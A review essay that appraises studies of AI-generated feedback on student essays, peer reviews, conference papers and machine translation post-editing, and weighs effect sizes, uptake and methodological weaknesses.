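Separating the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of students' choices requires a depth label for each comment as well as each change. By Yu and Xie's published counts, 29% of ChatGPT's comments were about meaning. If students had acted on both types of comment equally often, that share would have stayed the same among the comments they acted on, and most revisions would still have been shallow. Only 13% of the comments they acted on (98 of 740) were about meaning, so their choices cut the share by more than half. For the teacher's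 comments, the share fell from 22% to 8%.

Of ChatGPT's comments, 30% were about meaning, which was within the range for the four teachers who marked the same essays (15% to 31%). The students made many language errors, which any marker should have addressed.

Students had understandable reasons for not acting on the deeper comments. In a long comment, ChatGPT advised one student to add specific examples, improve the transitions and write a fuller conclusion, but the student made none of these changes. Yu and Xie think the student may not have known how, or may not have been motivated enough. The teacher's deeper comments were sometimes too vague to use, such as an instruction to write a sentence with "a more complex structure". Time also matters, as Bridwell's students made more high-level revisions when they had longer to work on the essay.

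A student can also respond to a comment about meaning with a superficial change. Told that she has ignored the almond milk market, she might just add "Almond milk will also be affected." Yu and Xie recorded the operations students used, and 30 of the 105 changes that followed ChatGPT's comments on meaning were substitutions, which could be new arguments or new adjectives. The 98 comments in the table are therefore the comments about meaning that students acted on, and fewer may have led to substantive revisions.

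### Do models raise the problem that matters most?

A critic can comment on content and still miss the main problem. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* argues that feedback tools often focus on a text's structure, particularly the introduction, when the main weakness is that the student has lost sight of the reader throughout.

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested this by making three damaged versions of each of 326 short stories. In the first, software translated the story into German and back ten times, which garbled the wording and sometimes the sense. In the second, they swapped two neighbouring sentences, and in the third, they deleted a sentence. Eight models then gave feedback on the originals and the damaged versions. Three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback, after writing their own so that they would read the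 story carefully.

The advice was mostly sound but often missed the biggest problem. GPT-4's suggestions scored 0.83 out of 1 for whether following them would improve the story, 0.76 for whether it would fix the biggest issue and 0.59 for whether it would repair the planted damage. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79, 0.70 and 0.50. Across all the models, feedback was much more likely to address garbled wording (0.58) than a missing sentence (0.37) or two swapped ones (0.38). Garbled wording is visible in the sentence itself, but a reader has to follow the story to notice a missing event.

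The raters agreed only weakly about which issue was biggest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.33, so no model could have satisfied all of them. The stories were also very short, and nobody revised one using the feedback. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better.

Asking a model for brief feedback may make it more likely to miss a story's main problem. Prompts that asked for a bulleted list and named the kinds of problem to look for scored 0.72 on the biggest issue, while prompts that asked the model to find the one problem in the story scored 0.44. A longer list has more chances to include the main problem, but the student has to work out which item that is and may start with the easiest.

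Models also comment on more than grammar. Rashkin and colleagues had a model sort human and model comments by type, and found that the human raters commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence, while the models commented more on style and on adding or removing information. A request for more detail is a comment on content, but it may be unrelated to what is wrong with the text.

Code review agents often comment on function, as CodeRabbit's did when it warned of an endless loop. Many projects already run programs that check formatting, so reviewers have less of it to mention. Developers can also test a comment about function by running the code, whereas a student has no similar way to test a claim that her argument is weak. Uptake doesn't fall with depth as it did among Yu and Xie's students. ByteDance's developers, for instance, edited the flagged lines more often after comments on data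 formats than after comments on spelling. But a wrong data format often needs only a one-line correction, so these comments may be about function and still be easy to act on, unlike the design comments that Atlassian's developers resolved less often.

### When surface edits are what the draft needs

Some drafts need little more than surface revision, despite its poor reputation among writing researchers. Yu and Xie's students had most of their difficulties with grammar and word forms, and a reader who can't follow a sentence can't judge the idea in it. A researcher checking the final proofs of an article shouldn't rewrite the argument. Someone proofreading a student's assignment shouldn't either, because the teacher is grading the student's argument.

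Revising more doesn't reliably mean revising better either. Bridwell's independent raters gave high marks to one of the least revised essays in her experiment, and their ratings of the most heavily revised essays ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom. Faigley and Witte's expert adults made fewer revisions than the advanced students did. Guislain offers a likely reason, drawing on Linda Flower's observation that writers also revise in their heads before they write anything down. A writer who has settled her argument before she starts may have only commas left to fix, and the changes between her drafts will look just like those of a student who ignored every difficult comment.

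## Whether revised essays improve

Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether feedback improved students' essays, because sorting the changes into surface and substantive ones doesn't show that. Some compare AI feedback with no feedback, some with the same general advice for everyone, and some with a teacher's comments. A tool could easily beat no feedback and still do no better than a teacher, so it helps to take the comparisons separately, starting with the weakest.

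Many of the trials report the gain as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from student to student:

d = (average with the feedback − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average student with the feedback scores higher than 58% of the comparison group. At 0.5 the figure is 69%, and at 0.8 it is 79%.

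### Students who came back for a second round

The largest set of graded revisions has no comparison group. It comes from *Democratizing Writing Support with AI*, in which Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci studied submissions to PEER, a free German website where pupils hand in a text and get feedback from GPT-3. Users submitted 23,650 texts between December 2023 and November 2024, and resubmitted 2,800 of them in a new version. Because the site has no user accounts, the researchers matched drafts by similar wording. OpenAI's o1 model then graded every version from 1 to 5. In earlier research, its overall grades had correlated at 0.74 with those of 37 teachers.

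Between the first and last versions, the overall grade rose for 19.3% of the texts, fell for 13% and stayed the same for 67.3%. The average grade rose by 0.067 points, as if one text in 15 had gone up a full grade and the rest hadn't changed. Conclusions improved the most, by 0.138 points. When the feedback on a first draft mentioned the conclusion, the conclusion grade rose in the next draft 25% of the time. When it mentioned linguistic style, the style grade rose only 11% of the time.

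Weaker drafts seemed to benefit most. Those that started with a 1 or 2 gained 0.39 points on average, those with a 3 gained 0.21, and those with a 4 or 5 lost 0.035. Bühler and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback helps weaker writers more, and it may. But we would expect some of this pattern from regression to the mean even if the feedback were useless. A draft that o1 happens to grade too harshly will tend to get a better grade next time, and one that it grades too generously will tend to get a worse one.

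The researchers say they can't make causal claims, because a teacher, a classmate or a second look might have produced the same improvement. Pupils who return for more feedback are also unusual, since they wrote only 15.5% of the texts. The method could understate the gains too. The researchers would have counted a text as new if a pupil rewrote it so thoroughly that the wording no longer matched, so some of the best revisions may be missing.

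Asking everyone to revise doesn't guarantee improvement either. Bühler and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Meyer, Jansen and Fleckenstein asked 937 German students in grades 7 to 9 to revise a text with automated feedback. A fifth changed nothing and 47% revised without improving, which leaves about a third who improved.

### Against no feedback

In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) ran an early randomised trial with 459 upper secondary students in Germany. The students wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them, then revised it either with feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo or with no feedback. A computer program scored the results. The feedback improved the revisions (d = 0.19).

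This is a small effect, and the trial was barely big enough to detect it. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough 95% interval around 0.19 runs from 0.01 to 0.37. An 80% chance of detecting an effect this small would require around 435 students in each group. The feedback had a larger effect on students' motivation (0.36) and positive emotions (0.34) than on what they wrote. The gain in writing could be smaller in ordinary lessons, where about half of the students who got AI feedback changed nothing.

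Chan, Lo and Wong (2024), in *Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI*, report a larger effect from Hong Kong. First-year university students had 30 minutes to write an essay for or against banning tablets and smartphones for children under five. A researcher then gave GPT-3.5-turbo 342 students' essays, along with the task and its learning objectives, and asked for up to 500 words of feedback on each. Another 576 students got only an email asking them to improve their essays. Everyone had five minutes to prepare and 20 minutes to revise. Two instructors marked each version, and the researchers averaged their marks.

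| | GPT-3.5 feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First essay | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| Revised essay | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Gain | 7.6 | 4.5 |

Students who received feedback gained 7.6 marks, but those without it gained 4.5 just by going back to their essays, so the feedback itself added about 3.1. The study reports the effect as a correlation of 0.208, which converts to a d of about 0.42.

The number of students this result covers is unclear. The researchers' statistical tests have 192 degrees of freedom, which fits 194 students rather than 918. Each published average also becomes a whole number when multiplied by 97, as it would if each group had 97 students. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 724. If the researchers analysed a random subset, the result is only less precise than it looks. If they chose the subset in some other way, we can't rely on the random assignment to make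 the groups comparable.

The same team published a second account in 2025, *The impact of generative AI on essay revisions and student engagement* (Lo, Wong and Chan). It gives the number of students as 1,102, but its statistical tests fit a sample of 232. The essay question is the same as in the first account, and the comparison group's gain is identical to six decimal places (4.474227), even though the scores printed beside it imply a gain of 4.88. The two accounts also differ on what the comparison group received. According to the later one's abstract, these students got no AI feedback, but according to its description of the procedure, they all got the same general guidance, which a teacher had written in advance. One student with AI feedback mentioned classmates who "just got a sheet of paper", which supports the second description.

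A third article, *Generative AI and Essay Writing* (2024), has nearly the same abstract, so it seems safest to count all three as one trial. Other researchers describe the trial differently than its procedure section does. Bühler and colleagues, for example, cite the 2025 version as a comparison against no feedback.

Even if the measured improvement is accurate, the advice itself may not have caused it. Chan and colleagues concede that the content of the feedback may not have been particularly helpful, and that it could have worked entirely by motivating students. The essay didn't count towards their grades, and the comparison group had to revise it without feedback. Students with feedback rated their motivation at 5.1 out of 10, against 3.4 for the others. One student said she had dreaded rereading the essay, "but now there was kind of a point to it". If motivation explains most of the gain,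 a vague critique might have worked almost as well as a precise one, and a trial like this would show little difference between them.

### Against advice that is the same for everyone

One way to deal with the motivation problem is to give the comparison group something to read too. Kinder and colleagues did this in 2025 with 269 trainee teachers, in a study that Bühler and colleagues summarise. The trainees had to diagnose a problem and justify their decision. Some got feedback that GPT-4 had adapted to their answer, and the others got a fixed text written by experts.

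The trainees with GPT-4's feedback justified their decisions better (d = 0.31) and wrote longer answers (d = 0.39), but their decisions were no more accurate. So feedback about a person's own text seems to improve their justifications in a way that general advice doesn't. A student revising an essay might similarly explain more fully why a price floor would help almond milk producers without noticing that she has the effect on oat milk backwards.

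The Hong Kong trial would also belong here if its comparison group did get general guidance. Its d of about 0.4 would then be more impressive, since it would be measured against that guidance rather than against no help.

### Against teachers

Schools usually want to know whether AI feedback is as good as what a teacher would write. The trials disagree, and most are small.

*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, by Farrokhnia and colleagues, is the clearest test of whether better feedback leads to better revisions. In the study, 70 graduate students revised an argumentative essay using comments from a teacher or an AI model. The model received either a plain instruction (a zero-shot prompt) or a prompt asking it to reason step by step before answering (a chain-of-thought prompt). The researchers rated the feedback and the essays with a rubric based on Stephen Toulmin's model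 of argument, which divides an argument into parts such as the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

The chain-of-thought feedback got higher ratings than the plain version and the teacher's comments. Yet the students who received it didn't improve their essays significantly more than the others, and the teacher's comments led to comparable gains. The researchers conclude that good feedback isn't enough by itself, and that how students engage with it matters a great deal.

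That may well be true, but the trial is too small to show it. With about 23 students in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true d is around 0.8. An advantage of 0.3 for the better feedback would be worth having, and this trial would probably have missed it. It's also possible that the rubric rewards things in a critique that don't matter much to someone revising.

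The quality of the model's feedback was also related to the quality of the student's first draft, while the teacher's was not. If the same holds for other models, one critic could look better than another just because its students wrote better or worse first drafts.

*Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich, 2025) compared feedback from teachers, fellow students and a language model without telling students which they had received. The teachers' feedback led to the largest improvements in scientific argumentation and formal quality, and the model's led to the smallest improvement overall. Distrust of AI can't easily explain this, because the students didn't know the source.

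The students did best with the teachers' feedback, even though they had rated it as less fair and harder to accept than the other two kinds and had said they were less willing to revise in response to it. Perhaps the teachers were more willing to point out serious problems.

A study in China found the opposite. *Chinese university EFL learners' essay revision and perceptions of the feedback* describes two university classes, 73 students in all, who revised a narrative essay in English during a lesson, one class using ChatGPT's feedback and the other the teacher's. The two classes had scored about the same on an earlier essay. The ChatGPT class got significantly higher marks for its revisions (equivalent to a d of about 0.7), but students with the teacher's comments found their feedback more useful and easier to use. Because there was only one class of each kind, other differences between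 the two lessons could have caused part of the gap in marks.

In both studies, the feedback that students rated more highly did not lead to the best revisions, so choosing between two critics by student preference would have meant picking the wrong one each time.

Other comparisons found neither source of feedback clearly better. Bühler and colleagues describe a six-week study by Escalante, Pack and Barrett (2023) in which university students learning English made similar progress whether their feedback came from GPT-4 or a trained human tutor. They also mention a comparison of feedback from ChatGPT and fellow students by Banihashem and colleagues (2024). ChatGPT described the essays in more detail and the students were better at finding problems, but neither kind of feedback significantly improved the writing.

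### Against teaching assistants working alone

In the economics course with the oat milk essays, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of letting teaching assistants draw on a model's suggestions when giving feedback. All the students got feedback from an assistant. The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 assistants.

The course has a detailed rubric for each essay, with items such as explaining that consumers and producers share the burden of a tax. For every item, GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. The comment boxes started out empty to discourage the assistants from relying too heavily on the model.

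The comparison was demanding because the assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course and spent a semester learning to give feedback. Without the model, they used the same interface and rubrics and could copy comments saved from earlier semesters. One group had the model's suggestions for the first assignment, and the groups swapped for the second.

| | With GPT-4o's suggestions | Assistant alone |
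|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Final draft | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average gain | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Criticisms and suggestions a student could act on | 89% | 76% |

Each essay's score is the weighted share of rubric items it met, on a scale of 100. Students with the AI-mediated feedback started three points behind and finished two points ahead. In the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for the first draft, the assignment, the student and the assistant, the estimated advantage is five points, or about two more rubric items.

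The reported effect size for this five-point gain is a d of 0.50, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. But scores on the final drafts had a standard deviation of 17 points, and 5 divided by 17 is about 0.3, which would move a student only to about the 62nd percentile. The 0.50 must therefore use a narrower spread, perhaps the variation that remains once the model has accounted for how strong each student is. Only the 0.3 can sensibly be compared with the 0.42 from Hong Kong, which uses the full spread of students' gains.

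GPT-4o also graded the essays, using the same steps it had used to prepare the suggestions. The researchers chose it because marks varied a lot between assistants, the assistants' marks on first drafts were only provisional, and nobody could have marked 1,366 essays to a single standard. To check the grades, an expert spent more than 13 hours making 2,100 separate judgments on 60 of the essays. GPT-4o agreed with the expert on 84.6% of them. Newer models did hardly any better, with 85.8% for GPT-5 and 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

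An essay has 35 rubric items, so that level of agreement means about five wrong judgments per essay, while the whole effect is about two items. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of essays. A bigger worry is that GPT-4o may have been more lenient with essays that had followed its own comments, which is a risk whenever the critic and the grader share a rubric. The researchers point out that the comments asked questions rather than supplying answers, so the model wasn't grading its own prose. But they don't report whether it agreed with the expert equally often in the two conditions, which we would need to know to check for this bias.

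Students also got nearly twice as much feedback when their assistant had suggestions to draw on, so an assistant who wrote 286 words unaided might have helped just as much. There is weak evidence that the content of the suggestions mattered as well as the amount. Final scores were about half a point higher for each critical comment from the model that an assistant inserted, but not significantly higher for each comment that assistants added themselves. Assistants didn't insert comments at random, though, so the difference could partly reflect which essays needed them.

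The extra words are part of the benefit for a university deciding whether to buy such a tool, since the assistants spent about as long on each essay either way. But the extra words also make it harder to tell from the result how good GPT-4o's critiques are.

The researchers assigned teaching assistants, not individual students, to the two conditions, and students had chosen their classes by time and availability. Students in the two conditions had done equally well on earlier exams, and the assistants swapped conditions, so a good assistant helped both groups. But there were only 22 combinations of assistant and assignment, so a few assistants who happened to teach one topic especially well could have shifted the result. The better drafts also brought no advantage on a later quiz.

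In the trial, assistants checked GPT-4o's comments before students received them. They overrode 11.3% of its judgments on the rubric items, so without the check some students would presumably have been told to fix things that weren't wrong. Lu and colleagues call for a direct comparison with AI-only feedback. Until someone runs one, we won't know whether the checks improved the feedback or only added time.

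### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Before chatbots, the results for automated feedback looked good. ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Fleckenstein and colleagues, which averaged the results of 20 studies of older essay-scoring software, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Across about 2,800 high school and college students, the software's feedback had a medium-sized effect on revisions or later writing tasks. Those programs had usually been built for one kind of task, so their results may not apply to a general chatbot.

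The evidence on language models is less clear. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pooled 41 studies, with 4,813 students in total, that compared AI feedback with human feedback. The average effect favoured AI, with a Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples) of 0.25. The 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. A separate analysis of studies in language and writing gave a similar result.

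The researchers say this indicates that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. But the interval is also compatible with AI feedback being slightly worse, or better by more than Lu and colleagues' 0.50. The finding of no significant difference is therefore inconclusive and doesn't show that the two are equally effective.

The writing studies also had high heterogeneity, meaning their results differ by more than chance would produce. As noted above, teachers were ahead in Weidlich's study, while ChatGPT was well ahead in the Chinese classes. A particular school can't predict its own results from an average of such studies. A teacher with 30 essays and a free afternoon is much harder for AI to match than one with 150 essays to return by Monday, and a pooled estimate can easily mix the two.

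*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better* (2026), a more recent meta-analysis, looked at both surface and deeper aspects of writing and found no significant effect for ChatGPT's feedback. A small true effect could explain the apparent conflict with the positive results from Germany and Hong Kong. With a d of around 0.2, some trials would reach significance and many would not.

### How large the gain is

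The table gives a rough estimate for each comparison. I set the ranges using judgment as well as arithmetic, because the trials differ in their tasks, students and graders.

| AI feedback compared with | Approximate gain (d) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.2 to 0.4 | The upper figure comes from the Hong Kong trial, with its unexplained numbers |
| General advice | About 0.3 for justifications, none for decisions | One study, and the task wasn't an essay |
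| A teacher's feedback | No consistent difference | Small trials that point in opposite directions |
| A teaching assistant alone, when the assistant can use AI suggestions | 0.3 to 0.5 | One trial, graded by the model that wrote the suggestions |

The best-supported finding is that essays improve slightly more with AI feedback than with no feedback. Two trials support this, and Meyer and colleagues' is the more trustworthy, so the true gain is probably nearer 0.2 than 0.4. That could still be worthwhile for a student who would otherwise get no comments, since a chatbot costs very little. For a student whose teacher does comment, there is no good evidence that replacing the teacher's feedback with a model's would improve her essay, and some evidence that it would make it worse.

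The result from the economics course is more encouraging, even at the lower estimate of 0.3, because the comparison group already had trained people, a detailed rubric and ready-made comments. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show that people and models together work better than either alone. The rubric might also account for a good part of the gain, since the researchers had spent months refining it with the instructors and none of the other trials used anything like it.

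The models named in the trials range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and a current one might produce larger gains. It's hard to say how much larger, because students seem to be part of what limits improvement. Ates (2026) compared four feedback designs in a field experiment at several sites and found that students' uptake partly explained why some designs did better than others. He suggests that the value of AI feedback may depend less on access to the AI than on whether students stay in charge of their own revisions.

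## Researchers, translators and other professionals as revisers

Researchers and translators decide for themselves what to revise. They usually know their subject better than students do, so we might expect them to reject good advice less often and accept bad advice less often. They may also have less to gain, because their drafts start out better. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, two of which are far larger than any of the student trials. One gave a model's comments to people reviewing scientific papers, and the other gave writing suggestions to people looking for freelance work.

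### Comments on peer reviews

Authors submitted 11,603 papers in 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. About four other researchers review each paper, and authors often complain that the reviews are short and vague. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could improve the reviews by commenting on them. The revisers were the researchers who wrote the reviews.

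The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were wrong or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked comments that only praised the reviewer or repeated what the reviewer had written. The system posted its comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and only that reviewer and the conference organisers could see them. Reviewers knew that a model had written the comments and were free to ignore them.

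The researchers randomly split the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The study's headline figure of over 20,000 reviews refers to the whole feedback group, but the system posted comments on only 18,946 of them. Among the other reviews in that group, it found nothing worth changing in 2,692, and its comments on 829 failed the automatic tests.

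Ignoring trivial edits, reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. These rates aren't quite comparable, because the control group includes reviews that the system would not have commented on. But even if nobody updated the 3,521 reviews in the feedback group that got no comments, the update rate for the whole group would be 22.4%, 13 points above the control group. The comments clearly prompted some reviewers to update their reviews, though nearly three quarters of those who received comments did not.

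The system posted 69,836 comments, usually three or four per review. To count how many comments reviewers followed, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5 compare the two versions of each updated review. Its labels matched theirs on 92% of 222 test comments. By this count, reviewers followed 12,222 comments, which is two thirds of those on the reviews they updated but less than 18% of all comments. Developers addressed a similar share, 19%, of the comments from CodeRabbit's GitHub tool. In 11% of the updated reviews, the reviewer changed something without following any comment.

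Uptake varied little with the subject of a comment, from 14% for comments about figures and formatting to 18% for comments asking for specific analyses, comparisons or references. Reviewers who got fewer comments were more likely to follow all of them, though it is easier to follow one comment than five.

Some of the changes took more work than others. One reviewer had complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. Prompted by the model to explain why that was a problem in this case, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had gone beyond the assumption and suggested what the authors could add. Another reviewer had written that a method's applications were too narrow, and pasted the model's two example questions for the authors into the review word for word. Both changes count as uptake and made the reviews more specific, but the second reviewer may have added no thinking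 of their own.

### Whether the reviews got better

Since the assignment was random, we can compare the two groups directly on anything that the researchers measured in both.

| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a review's length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply to the rebuttal | 110 words | 116 words |
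| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The differences in length are all statistically significant, but the difference in acceptance is not. For acceptance, the researchers compared papers with at least one review in the feedback group to papers with none.

Being selected for feedback added about 14 words to the average review. Reviews that reviewers updated after getting comments grew by 80 words, but that figure covers only reviewers who chose to revise. They were also more likely to have submitted early, so they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

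To measure quality, Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare the original and updated versions of 100 reviews without telling them which was which. They preferred the updated version 89% of the time. But the 100 reviews all came from reviewers who had received three or four comments and followed more than 60% of them, so the result is weak evidence about the typical review in the feedback group. The updated versions were also probably longer, and the paper cites research in which people judging peer reviews were biased by length.

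A bigger problem is that the judges compared each review only with its own first version, although some of the 2,103 people in the control group who updated a review presumably improved theirs too. The trial could have measured the quality gain by giving judges random samples of final reviews from both groups. Its randomised evidence therefore covers length and discussion but not quality.

Thakkar and colleagues take the longer rebuttals as a sign that authors were more engaged because the reviews were clearer. That is plausible, but a longer review with more requests also takes longer to answer, so some of the extra 48 words may just be extra work for the authors.

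The feedback had little effect on scores. Before the rebuttals, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group. During the rebuttals the figures were 31.7% and 30.6%. The average size of the changes didn't differ significantly between the groups in either period. This isn't much of a failure, since the researchers had told the model not to comment on scores or suggest new criticisms, and a reviewer can explain a weakness more clearly without changing the score.

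### Why most reviewers changed nothing

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers who had received comments and interviewed nine of them. Of those surveyed, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their review and 56.9% said they had. The second figure is more than double the rate in the trial, so respondents were probably unusually interested in the tool or remembered being more diligent than they were.

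Eleven reviewers who hadn't revised their reviews explained why. Several thought their review was already clear enough, and one found the repeated requests for "actionable items" redundant. Another complained that the model had commented only on how the review was expressed, and one cited laziness. On a seven-point scale, the 51 reviewers rated the comments 4.51 on average for relevance and 3.88 for being constructive. The second score is not significantly different from the neutral score of 4.

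Those complaints follow fairly directly from the system's design. The researchers built it to sharpen existing criticisms. It could point out a reviewer's misunderstanding of the paper only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage, so it seldom did. This reduced wrong comments, but it also meant that reviewers who had missed a paper's main weakness would get advice on wording their criticisms of minor ones.

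More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.037). Perhaps their reviews needed less work, or perhaps they were less willing to take advice from a model. Nobody rated their reviews, so we can't tell which. Chen and colleagues also tested several other background factors, none of which mattered. With that many tests, one result at this level could easily be chance.

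"Professional" is a loose term for the 51 people in this sample. Only five were postdoctoral researchers, and most of the rest were PhD students or had a master's-level background. They knew much more about machine learning than a first-year student knows about economics, but many were still learning how to review.

### Authors before a deadline

Reviewers are volunteers and gain little from revising a review. Authors have much stronger reasons to revise their papers, since acceptance at a major conference can affect their careers.

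The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions about matters such as reproducibility and error bars. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2024 trial of a tool in which GPT-4 read the paper and commented on each answer. Volunteers made 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the tool, 70% said it was useful and 70% said they would change their paper or checklist. The share with a positive view of its usefulness had been about 20 points higher before they used it.

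The planned changes were mostly small. Of the 35 responses that described a specific change, 14 were about giving fuller justifications for the checklist answers, and six were about adding details of experiments, data or computing. Five authors said they had received useful feedback that they couldn't follow because the paper was already at the page limit, a problem that improving the critic wouldn't fix.

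In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice. They changed at least one justification between submissions in 39 of the 40, and more than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. Where authors had changed a justification, GPT-4 rated the answer better the second time in 13% of cases and worse in 5%. Where they had changed nothing, it rated the answer better in 7% of cases and worse in 12%.

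The same model that had given the advice judged this apparent improvement. Goldberg and colleagues also showed that an author could get more lenient ratings by having an AI rewrite the justifications, including with made-up claims. A better rating may therefore mean only that the author had learnt what the tool rates highly. The researchers say they can't attribute the changes to the assistant.

The authors also found mistakes in the tool's feedback. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 said the tool was too strict. It treated one author's thought experiment as a real one and asked for details of the set-up. It also treated another paper as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability". Authors can see at once that such comments are wrong, an advantage students often lack when a comment is about theory or sources.

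### Deeper checks on papers

Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing time on the difficult ones and checks proofs and experiments in detail. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots that used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, one for authors submitting to the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC) in November 2025 and one for authors submitting to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in January 2026. Authors received a single report before the deadline, and reviewers never saw it.

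| Share of authors surveyed who said that... | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| They would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| It made the paper clearer or more readable | 85% | 87% |
| Its feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| It found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| They ran new experiments because of it | not asked | 31% |

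The last two rows describe substantive revision, which students rarely attempted. One author reported a bug that the team had missed for months and that required them to change or add seven or eight pages of technical material. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the tool found more gaps at ICML because papers there are less rigorous than those at a theory conference. The pilots also used different versions of the tool, so the comparison isn't exact.

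These are still authors' own accounts. The organisers' separate account of the ICML pilot, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues), reports 869 responses and about 4,500 papers, so at most about a fifth of the papers are represented. Authors whose proof the tool had helped them fix would also have had more reason to answer. According to the retrospective, the 35% applies only to papers that contained theory and the 31% only to papers with experiments. It also reports that 73.3% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the later paper gives 90.7%. The other figures in the two accounts agree to within a percentage point, and neither account explains this difference.

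The pilots had no comparison group, so we don't know how many authors would have found the gaps or run more experiments anyway in the last weeks before a deadline. Nobody compared the final papers either. Still, NeurIPS and ICLR have both cited the pilots' survey results when offering the tool to their own authors.

Jayaram and colleagues also tested the tool without revisers, on 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science. The papers contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The tool, this time running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 89.7% of the errors, while a single request to the same model found 55.2%. The researchers conclude that nearly all of the papers' authors would have caught the mistake if they had used the tool.

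That conclusion skips several steps, because the author still has to find the comment in a long report, believe it over her own proof, and fix the problem. The test also counted only the errors the tool found, not the false alarms mixed in with them. Jayaram and colleagues list mistaken claims that a proof is wrong among the most frequent complaints from the pilots. An author who has already dismissed two such claims might not read the third carefully.

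### Opinions about feedback on papers

Much of the other evidence on researchers is about their opinions of the feedback. The best-known example is a survey of 308 researchers from 110 institutions who received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Thakkar and colleagues report that 57.4% found the comments helpful and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, presents the work as a way to support researchers who struggle to get timely feedback, such as those early in their careers.

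Researchers' finding the comments helpful may be a good reason to offer them, but it isn't evidence that the papers improved. A researcher can find a comment helpful because it confirms what she already planned to do, or because it anticipates a reviewer's question that she then decides not to answer. The 82.4% also reflects a low bar, since most researchers can think of at least one useless review.

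The same applies to larger surveys. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference, where all 22,977 papers entering full review received a labelled AI review. In 5,834 survey responses, participants often preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compares a tool's comments on 20 computer architecture papers with those of human reviewers. The tool raised a significant share of the same issues and some new ones, but the comparison can't show whether any draft improved as a result.

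### Translators shown likely errors

Professional translators now spend much of their time correcting machine translations, work the industry calls post-editing. Some software highlights the words most likely to be wrong. A highlight is about the simplest critique possible, since it marks where a flaw may be and perhaps how severe it is, but doesn't explain or correct it.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether highlights help. The study involved 42 professional translators, but only 24 of them did the main editing task, half translating from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The others prepared materials or judged the results. Each of the 24 corrected machine translations of the same 64 documents, a mixture of medical abstracts and social media posts, in one of four conditions:

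- no highlights;
- highlights from a model trained on errors that people had marked;
- highlights where the translation system itself was uncertain;
- "oracle" highlights, marking words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when they corrected the same text.

Sarti and colleagues find that their field widely assumes highlights will become useful once they are accurate enough, and the oracle condition tests this assumption. If accuracy were the only obstacle, translators with oracle highlights should have done much better than the others.

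A study of Italian and Dutch translators found only modest differences between human-derived and automatic highlights. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Highlights sped up the Italian translators but made almost no difference to the Dutch ones, and individual translators differed far more than conditions did. Editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted, possibly because each highlight was another thing to think about.

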